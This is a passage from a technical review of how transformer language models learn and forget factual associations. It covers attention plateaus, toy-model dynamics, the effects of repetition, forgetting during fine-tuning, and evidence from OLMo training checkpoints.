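The model only partly reproduces the effect of population size. Under gradient flow, the time it needs to learn the subject is roughly proportional to S√R, so doubling the number of subjects roughly doubles that time. The biography plateau grows almost as fast, in proportion to the number of subjects raised to the power 0.81. But Zucchet and colleagues trained with AdamW, and under idealised Adam the model's exponent is between −0.25 and 0.25, depending on the token vectors.

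Much of this mismatch may come from the assumption that the model trains on the exact average loss at every moment, which in effect lets it learn from all subjects at once. A real model trains on only a small batch at each step, so its learning time has to grow with the number of subjects, whichever optimizer it uses.

Linear attention has no softmax, so tokens don't compete for a fixed total of attention. The model can attend more to "capital" without attending less to "France". In the version with a separate answer for every pair, the subject and relation weights don't affect each other's growth at all; the model just learns the subject more slowly. In the biography model, by contrast, attention patterns from early in training were worse than untrained ones, probably because they favoured the relation over the name. Learning the relation first may therefore have slowed that model's learning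 about people, which cannot happen in the linear model.

The experiment with an ordinary softmax head narrows this gap a little by showing that the relation-only stage also occurs when tokens do compete for attention. But Nichani and colleagues report the losses for this head and not its attention patterns, so we don't know whether attention to the subject first fell and then recovered, as the biography results suggest.

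The linear model also has no general routing it can reuse for new subjects. Each subject has its own attention weight, k(z), which changes only when that subject appears, so learning to attend to France doesn't help the model attend to Japan. In the analysis by Li and colleagues, all subjects have the same attention weight only because they start with equal weights and the data are symmetric across subjects.

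Data warm-up would therefore do little for this model. Training first on a small group would teach it the relations, which it learns quickly anyway, and every other subject would still start from tiny weights. But in the biography experiments, warm-up clearly helped the language model learn about people it hadn't seen in the first stage. To explain that benefit, a mathematical model needs attention weights that many subjects share, so that learning about one person can speed up learning about the next.

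## How attention and stored associations train each other

*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) studies a toy model that uses the same attention weights for every input, unlike the model Nichani and colleagues analysed. This toy model is too simple to store separate facts, but its equations show why attention and a weight matrix can both learn slowly for a long time and then suddenly speed up each other's learning.

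### One useful token among many

Each input is a sequence of T tokens, and each token is a vector of d random numbers with mean zero and variance 1/d. Only the last token, x(T), matters. The correct output is

y* = W* · x(T)

where W* is a fixed d × d matrix that the model has to discover. In a biography, x(T) would correspond to the person's name, W* to the associations that lead from names to answers, and the other tokens to the rest of the text.

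The model has a matrix W and one attention score a(t) for each position. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the model multiplies the weighted average of the tokens by W:

y = W · Σ softmax(a)(t) · x(t)

Training minimises the squared difference between y and y*. To succeed, the model must put all its attention on the last position and make W equal to W*. In his November 2025 talk, Zucchet said that factual recall needs the same two abilities: separating relevant information from noise and transforming it into the answer.

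The attention scores depend only on position, so what the model learns about where to look applies to every sequence. W* is also a single rule, and an improvement in W usually helps with many inputs.

### Two coupled equations

If W starts at zero and all attention scores start equal, two numbers are enough to describe the training. The first, w, measures how far W has moved in the direction of W*, and equals √d when the two matrices are the same. The second, Δa, is the last position's score minus the score of any other position. It determines the attention on the relevant token,

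α = 1 / (1 + (T − 1) · e^(−Δa))

which starts at 1/T. Under gradient flow, w and Δa change at the rates

dw/dt = α(√d − αw)/d − (1 − α)²w/(d(T − 1))

dΔa/dt = α(1 − α) · [w(√d − αw)/d + (1 − α)w²/(d(T − 1))]

The quantity √d − αw measures how far the output still is from the target. The terms containing it are the signal from the relevant token, and the remaining terms come from the irrelevant tokens. Early in training, W therefore learns at a speed proportional to α, and attention at a speed proportional to αw.

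At the start w is zero, so the second equation gives zero and attention doesn't change. While W is zero, the output is zero whichever tokens the model attends to, so changing the attention can't reduce the error. W does receive a signal, but a weak one, because the relevant token makes up only 1/T of the average. Once W has moved a little towards W*, more attention to the last token reduces the error. Attention to that token then rises, which strengthens the signal for W, and as W improves, the signal for attention gets stronger too.

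Solving the equations numerically for T = 512 and d = 64 shows how little of this appears in the loss.

| Time | w (8 when W equals W*) | Attention on the relevant token | Fall in loss since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.20% | 0.01% |
| 2,000 | 0.49 | 0.22% | 0.03% |
| 3,000 | 0.78 | 0.27% | 0.05% |
| 4,000 | 1.1 | 0.39% | 0.1% |

Time here is gradient-flow time, which corresponds to the number of small training steps multiplied by the learning rate. At time 4,000, W has covered about a seventh of the distance to W*, but attention has only doubled and the loss has hardly changed. A little after 5,000, attention rises from about 1% to more than half within a few hundred units of time, and the loss drops sharply.

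After the drop, attention becomes slower to learn than W. W quickly reaches the best value for the current level of attention, overshooting W* to compensate for attention below 1. Attention then slowly approaches 1, because the softmax responds less and less to further increases in the score.

The equations assume gradient flow and convenient starting values. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues also trained the toy model with ordinary stochastic gradient descent from random starting weights, using T = 256 and d = 256. Over five runs, the loss, the attention and w closely matched the equations' predictions.

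### How long the plateau lasts

Near the start, α is about (1 + Δa)/T and the noise terms are small, so the equations simplify to

dw/dt = λ(1 + Δa)

dΔa/dt = λw

where λ = 1/(T√d). The solution is w = sinh(λt) and Δa = cosh(λt) − 1. At first, w grows in proportion to λt and Δa only in proportion to its square. When λt is 0.1, for example, w is about 0.1 and Δa about 0.005.

T and d affect these equations only through λ, so the plateau's natural time scale is 1/λ, or T√d. Doubling the sequence length T doubles this time scale, and doubling d makes it 41% longer. The factor T comes from the relevant token's small share of the initial attention. The factor √d arises because a larger matrix has more directions to learn, each with a weaker signal.

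The simplified equations also give an estimate of the time until the loss has fallen by a fraction ε:

(T√d / 2) · ln(2ε · T√d)

For T = 512, d = 64 and a fall of 80%, this is about 18,000, more than three times the length in simulations. The simplification replaces e^Δa with 1 + Δa, which badly underestimates how fast attention grows once Δa is no longer small. If we keep the exponential, the early equations become

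dw/dt = λ · e^Δa

dΔa/dt = λw · e^Δa

Dividing the second equation by the first gives dΔa/dw = w, so Δa = w²/2. The time until attention takes off is T√d times the integral of e^(−w²/2) from zero to infinity, which is about 1.25 · T√d when T and d are large. For T = 512 and d = 64, that is about 5,100.

The simulations support this scaling. Defining the plateau as the time until the loss reaches a fifth of its initial value, the researchers fitted the law

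1.51 · T^0.99 · B^(−0.99) · d^0.49

where B is the number of times the relevant token appears in the sequence. The fit is very close (R² = 0.999), and the exponents of T and d are almost exactly the predicted 1 and 1/2. With T = 512, d = 64 and B = 1, the law gives about 5,600.

### Repetition within a text and across texts

When the relevant token appears B times, its copies together receive B/T of the initial attention instead of 1/T. The early growth rate becomes B/(T√d), as if the sequence were B times shorter. With B = 4, the plateau in the example shrinks from about 5,600 to about 1,400.

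In his talk, Zucchet gave the example of a Harry Potter chapter, which mentions Harry many times. The toy model would predict a shorter plateau when biographies repeat the person's name in every sentence than when they give it only once, but the biography study did not test this.

Repetition across texts works differently. With probability p, the researchers replaced the relevant token with one special vector, the same each time, so that it appeared in many different sequences. This resembles a corpus that mentions Harry Potter more often than Sirius Black. The plateau then lasted about

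2.15 · (T√d / √(p²d + (1 − p)²))^1.02

At p = 0, this predicts a plateau about twice as long as the earlier law does, so it is safer to use it only for comparing values of p. For d = 64, the plateau is 17% shorter at p = 0.1, 45% shorter at p = 0.2 and 70% shorter at p = 0.4. The reduction is greater when d is larger, reaching 70% at p = 0.2 for d = 256. As p approaches 1, the dependence on d disappears, because the model needs to learn only one direction before attention can improve rapidly.

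W learns to handle the repeated vector first, which gives attention a useful signal early. Because attention depends only on position, it then rises for all sequences, and this speeds up the learning of everything else. The plateau is shorter even when the test sequences don't contain the repeated vector. This may explain the celebrity and warm-up results.

The benefit is temporary. The relevant token comes from inputs other than the special vector in only a share 1 − p of the sequences, so W learns those inputs more slowly once attention is in place, and a model trained without repetition eventually overtakes one trained with it. The biography experiments with uneven sampling showed the same trade-off.

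The toy model does not overfit, because given enough time it reaches W* for any p below 1. Larger models can learn shortcuts that work only for the repeated items, so the law for p describes how fast a model learns but not how well it generalises.

### Standard transformers and Adam

To see how far the theory carries over, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers and four attention heads per layer on a harder version of the task. The relevant token appeared at a random position, and an extra number in its vector marked it as relevant. The optimizer was Adam. The loss still went through a plateau followed by a sharp drop, and the plateau's length in training steps was close to

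0.76 · d^1.29 · T^0.80 · B^(−0.80)

Longer sequences and larger d still delayed learning, and repetition within a sequence helped, but the exponents differed from those the theory predicted. The researchers varied the optimizer and the task to find out why.

| Model and training | Exponent of d | Exponent of T |
|---|---|---|
| Toy model, gradient flow | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| One-layer transformer, stochastic gradient descent | 1.44 | 1.07 |
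| One-layer transformer, Adam | 1.31 | 0.57 |
| Two-layer transformer, Adam | 1.29 | 0.80 |
| Transformer, Adam, relevant token always in the same position | 1.22 | 0.29 |

Adam reduced the effect of sequence length and was up to nearly 100 times faster than stochastic gradient descent on the hardest versions. This makes sense if weak gradients cause much of the delay, because Adam scales them up. Keeping the relevant token in one position reduced the effect of length further. Adding layers or heads had little effect on the exponents. The theory therefore predicts the direction of these effects in a transformer, but its numerical predictions don't apply to the biography experiments.

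Repetition across sequences also made the transformer learn faster, especially for large d. But the differences no longer followed a power law, partly because the end of the plateau was harder to locate.

The team then tried a task in which the answer is in the text. The model reads a list of pairs of letters, followed by one letter from the list, and has to give that letter's partner. If the list contains "Z Y" and ends with "Z", the answer is "Y". Transformers usually solve this with two attention layers, one that links each letter to its partner and another that finds the right pair. With N pairs and a vocabulary of M letters, the plateau grew as

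0.55 · M^0.79 · N^2.25

so doubling the number of pairs made it almost five times as long. The researchers suspect that the exponent of N is so high because the two attention patterns depend on each other, much as attention and W do in the toy model, but they have no theory of this yet. Repetition within a sequence made learning up to four times faster, and repetition across sequences up to twice as fast. Too much repetition hurt performance on sequences without it, because the model could learn to choose the most frequent partner instead of finding the right pair.

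A longer text can shorten the plateau. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns (2026)* measures plateaus in transformers that predict cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. Context length had the greatest effect on the plateau, but increasing it at first made the plateau shorter, because the extra steps contained useful information about the rule. Every added token in the toy model is noise, whereas a longer passage about a person may repeat the name or state more facts, so it could either lengthen or shorten the plateau.

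### Learning a table in three steps

The toy model learns one rule. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) analyses a task closer to that of a language model, which has to store many unrelated facts. Each sequence has L tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of V. One of them is informative, and each possible informative token has its own answer, so the model has to store V separate associations. The task does not include relations.

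The model has one attention layer and random d-dimensional token vectors. Because d is smaller than V, stored associations interfere with each other. The same extra vector marks the informative token in every sequence, representing the work of earlier layers that the analysis leaves out. The model can learn to attend to this mark instead of learning a separate attention weight for each token.

The analysis covers a short training procedure with N example sequences. The attention weights and the value matrix, which stores the associations, both start at zero.

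1. With attention spread evenly, they update the value matrix by a small step.
2. They update the attention weights by a large step, using the associations from the previous update.
3. They update the value matrix again, now that attention can select the informative token.

The first update contains a faint copy of the correct table, with a strength of about 1/(VL), along with noise of about 1/√(LVN). With V = 1,000 tokens, sequences of length L = 100 and N = 10,000 examples, the table has a strength of 0.00001 and the noise 0.00003. The table is far too weak to give confident answers, so the model's predictions are still almost uniform. Attention can learn from it anyway, because the attention update adds up the signal over all the examples. The signal always points towards the same mark, while much of the noise cancels out.

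The main theorem states when this works. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, accuracy approaches 100% for large vocabularies if

1/(VL²) ≥ 1/(N√L · d · min(d, L)) + 1/(N√(Vd) · min(d, L)) + 1/(Nd√m)

The left side is the signal that pulls attention towards the mark. The right side has three sources of error: random variation in the examples, a bias that arises because the token vectors don't average to exactly zero, and, if the model has a feed-forward layer with m units, noise from that layer. The theorem also requires enough parameters to store the table and enough examples for every token to appear as the informative one.

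Doubling the sequence length L cuts the signal to a quarter. More examples, longer token vectors and a wider feed-forward layer reduce the errors. A model can therefore be large enough to store all the associations and still fail to learn them, because its attention never concentrates on the informative token.

For the model without a feed-forward layer, the condition becomes

d² ≥ max(V, V^(2/3) · L^(8/3) / N^(4/3))

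The first term in the maximum is the storage requirement, and the second is what attention needs in order to learn. If N is only slightly larger than V, storage is the stricter requirement for sequences up to a length of about V^(5/8), or roughly 300 tokens for a vocabulary of 10,000. For longer sequences, the model needs more parameters or more examples than storage alone requires.

The experiments broadly matched the predictions. When L grew in proportion to V and N only slightly faster, the necessary number of parameters grew as V^2.02, close to the predicted V^2. When N grew as V^1.5, the exponent fell to 1.42, compared with a prediction of about 1.3. But these thresholds are for accuracies of only 10% to 15%, so they are better evidence of when learning begins than of what complete recall requires.

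Training longer with Adam, for 16 passes through the data, reduced the number of parameters needed. More data and shorter sequences still helped, but the exponents changed during training and with the batch size. The three-step analysis is therefore best read as describing the beginning of training.

### Which moves first?

In these theories, the stored associations change before attention does. A recent proof suggests that the order can affect whether a model learns at all. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) studies a model with one attention head that has to decide whether a sequence contains a particular symbol. The model can learn the task through one update of the output layer, then one of the attention weights, then further training of the output layer. But if it starts with uniform attention and takes the attention step first, then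 for at least one choice of symbol even the best possible output layer leaves a substantial error. Training only one of the two layers also fails. The task involves no facts, and the negative result about order covers only a single attention step, but the proof supports the idea that attention needs an output layer that already contains some useful information.

Learning associations quickly can also reduce the need for sharper attention. *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models (2026)* analyses the case where the output weights learn fast enough to bring the loss close to zero while attention is still spread out. With little error left to correct, the two parts largely stop improving each other, and attention tends to settle at a weight such as 0.4 on the relevant token.

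This can be reconciled with the biography study, where attention patching showed that routing forms during the plateau, before the model can recall facts. The two results use different measures of what the model has stored. The toy model's W moves first, but this early change hardly affects the loss, and most of W's learning comes after attention has risen. The biography study measured stored facts by attribute loss and accuracy, which could easily miss such faint associations. The toy model's loss had fallen by only 0.1% when attention had doubled. The same fall from the biography study's baseline of 6.8 would be 0.007, far too small to see on the published curves.

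Both results could then describe the same sequence, in which the model first forms weak associations between some names and answers. These make attending to the name useful for predicting the answer, so training increases attention to it. This strengthens the learning signal at the name, and the model learns the remaining associations.

The proofs and simulations establish this sequence for simple one-layer models. In the biography model, the evidence shows only that attention improves before the loss drops. Nobody has measured whether weak name-to-answer associations exist early in the plateau, so their existence there is an inference. In his talk, Zucchet offered the toy model as an explanation of the biography plateau. Repetition has similar effects in both models, which supports his explanation but doesn't rule out other causes.

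An important difference is that the relation seems to draw attention away from the name early in the biography model's training, while the toy model has no relation and starts with uniform attention. The toy model's early growth rate is the relevant token's initial attention divided by √d, so halving that attention would double the time the early growth takes. But none of these models includes both a relation that competes for attention and routing that many subjects share.

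The toy model may also help explain why the recurrent Hawk model has a plateau. Learning starts slowly because two learned quantities multiply each other and both begin small, which can happen without softmax attention. The researchers point out that networks with two linear layers behave similarly. In Hawk, the two quantities could be how well the model keeps the name in its state and how strongly it associates the name with an answer.

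Researchers could look for the weak associations directly by taking a biography model from early in its plateau, giving it attention patterns from a model fully trained on different people, and testing it without further training. If the associations exist, the correct answers should on average be slightly more likely than under the no-knowledge baseline. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the early model's other layers might not work properly with attention patterns they were not trained with.

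## Teaching new people to a trained model

If the routing that forms during the plateau works for any name, a trained model should only need to add facts about new people to its stored associations, without rebuilding the routing. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by further training finished models on biographies of new people. The models eventually learned the new facts, and their attention patterns hardly changed. But they lost much of their knowledge of the original people long before they had learned much about the new ones.

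### Overconfidence on unseen subjects

Part of the difficulty arises before fine-tuning starts. During the original training, the researchers also measured the model's attribute loss on 16,000 people whose biographies it never read. During the plateau, the loss is at the no-knowledge baseline for everyone. Shortly after the plateau ends, the loss on the unseen people rises above the baseline, just as the loss on the people in the training text falls below it. Ideally, the loss on the unseen people would stay at the baseline.

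A loss above the baseline means that the model favours particular answers without good reason, which Zucchet and colleagues call hallucination. Training does not discourage this. Every name in the training text belongs to someone the model is learning about, so the model is never penalised for guessing confidently about anyone else.

A simple associative memory behaves in the same way. In the earlier example, Zhu has the vector (1, 0) and Lovelace has (0, 1). A person with the vector (0.8, 0.6), about whom the memory contains nothing, still gets a score of 0.8 for Shanghai, 0.6 for London and 0 for every other city. The top score is lower than the 1 that Zhu gets for Shanghai.

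The biography model was also less confident about people it had not been trained on than about those it had. Its top answer had a lower probability on average, and it spread its probability over more answers. Confidence could therefore help to detect invented answers, at least when comparing large groups of people. The researchers suggest that this gap in confidence would narrow if a memory of fixed size held more names, since they would then lie closer together, but they left this for future work.

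### Fine-tuning on new people

In the main experiment, Zucchet and colleagues took a model trained on 64,000 people and continued training it on 1,000 to 16,000 new people. They used a constant learning rate of 0.00003, less than a tenth of the default peak rate in the original training.

Knowledge of the original people dropped sharply within about a hundred steps, while knowledge of the new people grew much more slowly. The drop was worse when there were more new people. With 16,000 new people and batches of 128, a hundred steps contain less than one biography per new person on average, so the drop begins before the model has been trained on any biography of many of them.

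The loss on the original people rose close to the no-knowledge baseline, but the model's accuracy on them stayed above zero. The two measures can differ because confident mistakes add a lot to the loss. A model that still recalls some facts and is confidently wrong about others can have the same average loss as one with no knowledge of these people.

The researchers then tried replay, which mixes biographies of the original people into the fine-tuning text. They used 4,000 new people and made each original person between 1/32 and 2 times as likely to appear as a new one. There were 16 times as many original people, so even the lowest setting devoted a third of the text to them. When original and new people were equally likely to appear, the original people's share was 94%, which left about eight biographies of new people in each batch. Replay helped the model regain lost knowledge and reduced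 the final damage, but it did little to prevent the initial drop.

Fine-tuning on people the model had already seen did not cause the same rapid loss of other knowledge. The researchers returned to their run with 8,000 celebrities and trained the model further on the 120,000 rarely seen people. Accuracy on this group rose from about 50% to nearly 70%. Group size therefore can't explain the collapse with new people, since this group was much larger than any group of new people. Half of the facts in the text were already familiar, which may have worked like replay, but replay didn't prevent the initial drop with new people. The model's existing associations with each name seem to matter more.

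*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports a similar contrast in question answering. A model's accuracy on held-out known facts fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned new facts, but stayed stable when it trained only on known ones.

### What stable attention patterns show

Zucchet and colleagues repeated their attention measurements while fine-tuning a model on 4,000 new people without replay, to check whether the new names had disrupted the routing and left the stored facts intact. The last token of the name still attended to the rest of the name, and the position that predicts the answer still attended to the name, about as much as before. The results were nearly the same for biographies of the original people and the new ones.

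This is good evidence that the model's attention patterns carry over to names it has never seen. The model also eventually learned the new people's facts, so attention patterns close to the old ones must be good enough for recalling them.

But as before, what a head reads from the name can change while its attention pattern stays the same, and averages could hide changes in a few important heads. A direct test would be to freeze the weights that compute the attention patterns during fine-tuning. If the old routing is fully reusable, the model should learn new people as quickly as it does without freezing. If changes in routing don't cause the forgetting, it should also forget the original people just as quickly.

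#### When fine-tuning does change attention

Earlier work had found that fine-tuning could draw attention away from the subject. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, studied models that learn to answer questions about facts already in their training data. In their mathematical model, a single attention head reads two tokens, the subject and a question token that stands for the relation. The question token is new, so the model has to learn how much attention to give it.

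A fact's salience here means how strongly the model's value matrix promotes the correct answer when the model processes the subject. If salience is high, attending more to the subject lowers the loss. If it is low, the question token may be more useful because it points to plausible answers, and training then moves attention towards it. Since every question about that relation contains the same token, this shift reduces attention to all subjects, including those whose facts the model has stored well. Attention routing that many subjects share can therefore harm recall as well as help it.

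To test this in the language model Llama-7B, Ghosal and colleagues used questions about countries, sports and occupations whose answers were always "USA", "soccer" or "actor". They fine-tuned one copy on questions about popular subjects and another on questions about obscure ones, then tested both on questions with other answers. The copy trained on popular subjects answered 44.5% correctly, and the copy trained on obscure subjects answered 37.4%. The latter also paid less attention to the subject.

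The prompt format may explain why the biography model's attention was more stable. Its fine-tuning text had the same format as its original training text, so it could reuse its existing attention patterns. Ghosal and colleagues trained their models to answer in a new format, which required attention to change more. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) also examines how attention to people's names changes when a model learns new knowledge, and proposes adding some known facts late in training to restore that attention. Attention therefore does not always stay as stable during fine-tuning as it did in the biography experiment.

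### How new entries corrupt old ones

Zucchet and colleagues suspected that learning new people alters the stored associations themselves. They tested this with a small feed-forward network that has 256 hidden units and no attention. It learns to link random 64-number vectors, which stand for names, to 30 possible answers. They trained it on 8,192 pairs and then on new ones.

The network showed the same main effects as the language model. It lost old associations quickly and learned new ones more slowly, and replay helped only partly. Further training on old pairs again gave results similar to those for rarely seen people. The damage can therefore occur without any change in attention. This doesn't prove that the feed-forward layers cause the damage in the language model, where attention heads may also store facts.

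Interference in the associative-memory matrix W shows how the damage can happen. Suppose the model trains on a new person b, and that the answer vectors are at right angles to each other. A training step of size η changes an old person a's score for answer c by

η · (e(b) · e(a)) · (t(c) − p(c))

where e(a) and e(b) are the two people's vectors, t(c) is 1 if c is the correct answer for b and 0 otherwise, and p(c) is the probability that the model gives c for b.

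For example, suppose the new person was born in Cairo, but the model gives London a probability of 0.9. If η is 1 and the two people's vectors overlap by 0.1, the step lowers the old person's score for London by 0.09 and raises their score for Cairo by up to 0.1. If the old person was born in London, this weakens a correct memory. A model without overconfidence would give London a probability of 1/800, and the step would lower the old person's score for London by only about 0.0001. This is one way overconfidence about strangers could make fine-tuning more harmful.

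The total damage depends on whether the changes cancel. Suppose training on each of 1,000 new people changes the old person's score for the same answer by one unit times the two people's overlap. If the overlaps are randomly 0.1 or −0.1, the changes mostly cancel and typically add up to about 3 units, compared with 100 if every overlap is 0.1.

### Switching between groups of people

Zucchet and colleagues studied how a model's ability to learn changes during training, which a single round of fine-tuning on a finished model can't show. They used the run described earlier, in which a model trained on eight groups of people in turn, and similar runs with four or sixteen groups.

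The model learned later groups faster than earlier ones, until the falling learning rate slowed all learning. The researchers think this is because its attention patterns had improved, and attention patching with patterns from the run with eight groups supports this explanation. If the model had needed to build new routing for each group, it should have gone through a full plateau every time. Familiarity with the templates and answers could also have helped, as it could have with data warm-up.

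As training went on, the model became better at learning new people. Forgetting was much faster than learning, and it also became faster as training went on, with the model losing more of what it knew about earlier people.

The improvement in learning also had limits. In a longer run, with 32 groups of 8,000 people over 64,000 steps, changing groups many times while the learning rate was still high made the model worse at learning later groups. A run with a constant learning rate suggested the same effect. Near the end of the longer run, when the learning rate was very small, the model had trouble learning new groups but also forgot less, so it could remember more about the second-to-last group than about the last one. After enough changes of group, it still forgot the earlier people.

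In some runs with a small learning rate, recall of an earlier group dropped and then partly recovered, although the model never saw those people again. This suggests that the model still stored some of the facts it had failed to recall.

### Facts that become inaccessible and return

Earlier work tried to distinguish facts a model has lost from facts it still stores but can't recall. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) trained a model on biographies of 100,000 people and then on questions about the same people, so that it learned the question format without learning new facts. The model was then trained on 20,000 new people. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, note that brief training on a few old examples could reverse some of the forgetting in the 2025 study.

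Palit and colleagues, including Zucchet, examined a case in which recall returns without any old examples. They trained a small transformer on two groups of 2,000 people, A and B. They split the possible answers for each relation into two halves, one for each group. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from B's half.

Recall of A's facts fell to 12% before the model had learned the new facts, then partly recovered, then declined again more slowly. At the lowest point, 86% of A's correct answers still ranked above every other answer in A's half. The model still linked most of A's people to the correct answers, but it now ranked answers from the other half higher.

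#### A shared change and an individual one

To explain this, Palit and colleagues use an associative memory in which the vectors for different facts share a common part. This makes sense for biographies, where questions about the same relation use similar words. If μ is the common vector and e(i) is specific to fact i, the full vector is

k(i) = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · e(i)

The overlap between any two of these vectors is then about α. A first matrix turns each vector into a hidden vector h(i), a normalisation step rescales it to a fixed length, and a second matrix gives the answer scores. When the network trains on n new facts, an old fact a and a new fact b move at roughly

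dh(a)/dt = −α · δ̄

dh(b)/dt = −δ(b)/n − α · δ̄

Here δ(b) is the gradient of the new fact's loss with respect to its hidden vector, and δ̄ is the average of these gradients over all the new facts.

The network's predictions for old facts therefore change only because those facts share something with the new ones. With α = 0.5 and 128 new facts, the average error has a weight of 1/2, while a new fact's own error has a weight of 1/128. The network first learns what the new facts have in common, such as which half their answers come from, and applies this to the old facts too. Learning the individual facts takes much longer, so recall of the old facts can get worse before the network has learned the new ones.

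Normalisation explains the recovery. It fixes the length of the hidden vector, so as the shared change grows, the parts specific to each fact shrink. At first this lowers the loss, because the specific parts of the new facts still lead to wrong answers. Once the network has learned the new facts, these parts lead to the right answers and the shared change interferes with them. Further training therefore reduces the shared change, and old facts become accessible again.

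Removing the part of the weight change that acts on the common vector shows how much the network still knows about A.

| Share of A's facts recalled by the simple network | At the lowest point | After about 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Without the correction | 17% | 55% |
| With the shared change removed | 100% | 91% |

The fall from 100% to 91% comes from changes specific to individual facts, which accumulate and don't reverse. When the network recalled one of A's facts wrongly, it gave the answer to the new fact with the most similar vector twice as often as the answer to a randomly chosen new fact. Such errors are expected when entries in an associative memory overlap.

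Replay mainly reduced the shared change. When the researchers replayed 16 of A's 128 facts in every batch, recall of A's other facts fell to 50%, compared with 17% without replay. By the end of fine-tuning, recall of those facts was 62% with replay and 54% without it. In the original study's language model, by contrast, replay helped more at the end than at the start. But in that study the researchers could replay anyone from the original population, and they measured recall over that whole population.

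#### How much this explains

In the transformer, the shared change came mainly from the attention layers' value and output weights, which determine what heads read and write. The weights that set the attention patterns contributed little, which fits the original experiment, where those patterns were stable. This transformer had no feed-forward layers, so its attention layers had to store the facts. The same collapse and recovery occurred in a version with feed-forward layers, and recall also collapsed in the pretrained OLMo 2 1B model.

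The shared change doesn't fully explain the original collapse. When Palit and colleagues gave the new people answers from both halves, recall of the old facts declined slowly and steadily. Zucchet and colleagues describe no such split in their data, yet they saw a rapid drop. A small group of new people might have an uneven mix of answers by chance, but this should matter less with larger groups, which did more damage in their experiment. Their models had to keep facts about 64,000 people instead of 4,000, so interference between individual facts may have been stronger.

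Preventing the collapse also doesn't preserve the old facts in the long run. In the simple network, removing the shared change at every training step prevented the collapse and still let the network learn the new facts. But after 5,000 steps, recall of the old facts was 45%, compared with 51% when the shared change was left in.

### Learning new routing for stored facts

Fine-tuning can also teach a model a new way to use its stored facts without changing them. Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, analyse this case mathematically. Their model has one attention head and a feed-forward layer that already contains all the facts, and they train only the attention.

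The prompt gives two examples of a relation without naming it, followed by a third country, as in "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo, Italy". The model has to identify the relation (capital) and then give the answer (Rome). The feed-forward layer can return any part of a fact when it receives the other two, so it returns "capital" when it receives France and Paris.

The difficulty is that attention mixes all the words together. With equal attention on the first four words, the model can't tell the correct relation from one that links France to Tokyo and Japan to Paris, since both involve the same four words. If v₁ to v₄ are the attention weights on these words, the correct relation's advantage is proportional to

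(v₁ − v₃) · (v₂ − v₄)

This is zero when all four weights are equal. It is 0.09 when France and Paris each have a weight of 0.4 and Japan and Tokyo each have 0.1, so the model can identify the relation by concentrating on one example.

In the simplest case, with three subjects, training first reaches a saddle point where the model attends equally to the four words. A small random change to the attention scores then lets the model favour one example over the other. For larger sets of facts, Huang and colleagues prove that the number of training prompts needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of subjects. In their experiments, eight prompts were often enough for the model to identify the relation with high accuracy.

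A model can therefore learn a general way of using its facts from far fewer examples than there are facts, but it can't learn an unrelated fact about a new person without training on that fact. In the proof, the attention scores depend only on a word's position, so the routing works for every subject by design. But a similar pattern appeared in a small model when the researchers trained the feed-forward layer on the facts first and then fine-tuned the whole attention layer.

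The training prompts also include the relation's name as an intermediate answer. Huang and colleagues prove that without it, this one-layer model can't exceed an accuracy of one third when only its attention scores for positions are trainable.

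## Evidence from the training checkpoints of larger language models

The biography models learned only from biographies, so recalling facts was most of what they had to do. A large language model learns facts alongside grammar, programming, arithmetic and everything else in its training text. Researchers have to examine it repeatedly during training to find out whether it also builds its recall circuit before it learns many facts. A few developers make this possible by publishing checkpoints and the training text. Much of the work so far uses OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI.

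### Facts about places and people in OLMo-7B

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) followed 160 well-known facts through the training of OLMo-7B, a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters. They tested 40 checkpoints, spaced 5,000 steps apart, from 20 billion to 838 billion training tokens, as well as the finished model, which had trained on 2.7 trillion.

The facts belong to ten relations. In seven, with 113 facts, the answer is usually a place, such as a country's capital or the city where a company has its headquarters, but is sometimes an official language or an athlete's sport. In the other three, with 47 facts, the answer is the name of a book's author, a film's director or a company's chief executive. At each checkpoint, the researchers tested whether the model ranked the first token of the right answer above every other token.

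Accuracy first reached 80% at about 105 billion training tokens for the place facts and at about 294 billion for the name facts. The right token was often among the model's ten highest-ranked tokens before it ranked first. For official languages, it was in the top ten for all 14 countries at the first checkpoint, but it ranked first for all of them only after about 84 billion training tokens.

This resembles the relation-only stage, since a list of ten common official languages would include the right answer for many countries. The same could happen with names, because the test scores only the first token, and a list of common first names such as "Robert" would include the right token for some films. But Hakimi and colleagues do not report whether the model ranked the same ten candidates highest for every subject, so the model may already have learned something about each one.

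They think names took longer because the training text mentions many more prominent people than prominent places, which gives the model more candidates to choose from. Frequency could also explain the delay. By their own counts, the subjects and answers in the place group occur about 92,000 times each on average, compared with about 2,000 times in the name group. The biography models also learned sooner about people who appeared more often. Since the name facts involve both more possible answers and rarer names, the study can't separate the two causes.

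The choice of facts also limits the results. The researchers kept only facts for which the finished model gave the right first token a probability above 75%. Accuracy therefore had to end near 100%, and the curves can't show how many facts the model never learned, or learned and then lost.

### General and specialised components

Hakimi and colleagues also tracked which parts of the model contributed to each prediction. They worked backwards through the network from the predicted token, keeping only the connections whose contribution exceeded a threshold. They then gave each attention head the broadest role it qualified for. The table shows how many of the model's 1,024 heads had each role.

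| Role | The head contributes to more than 10% of | First checkpoint | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | all tokens in the test sentences | 94 | 233 |
| Entity | subject and answer tokens | 0 | 13 |
| Relation-answer | answer tokens for one relation | 8 | 78 |
| Answer-specific | answer tokens for one fact | 11 | 99 |
| All active heads | | 113 | 423 |

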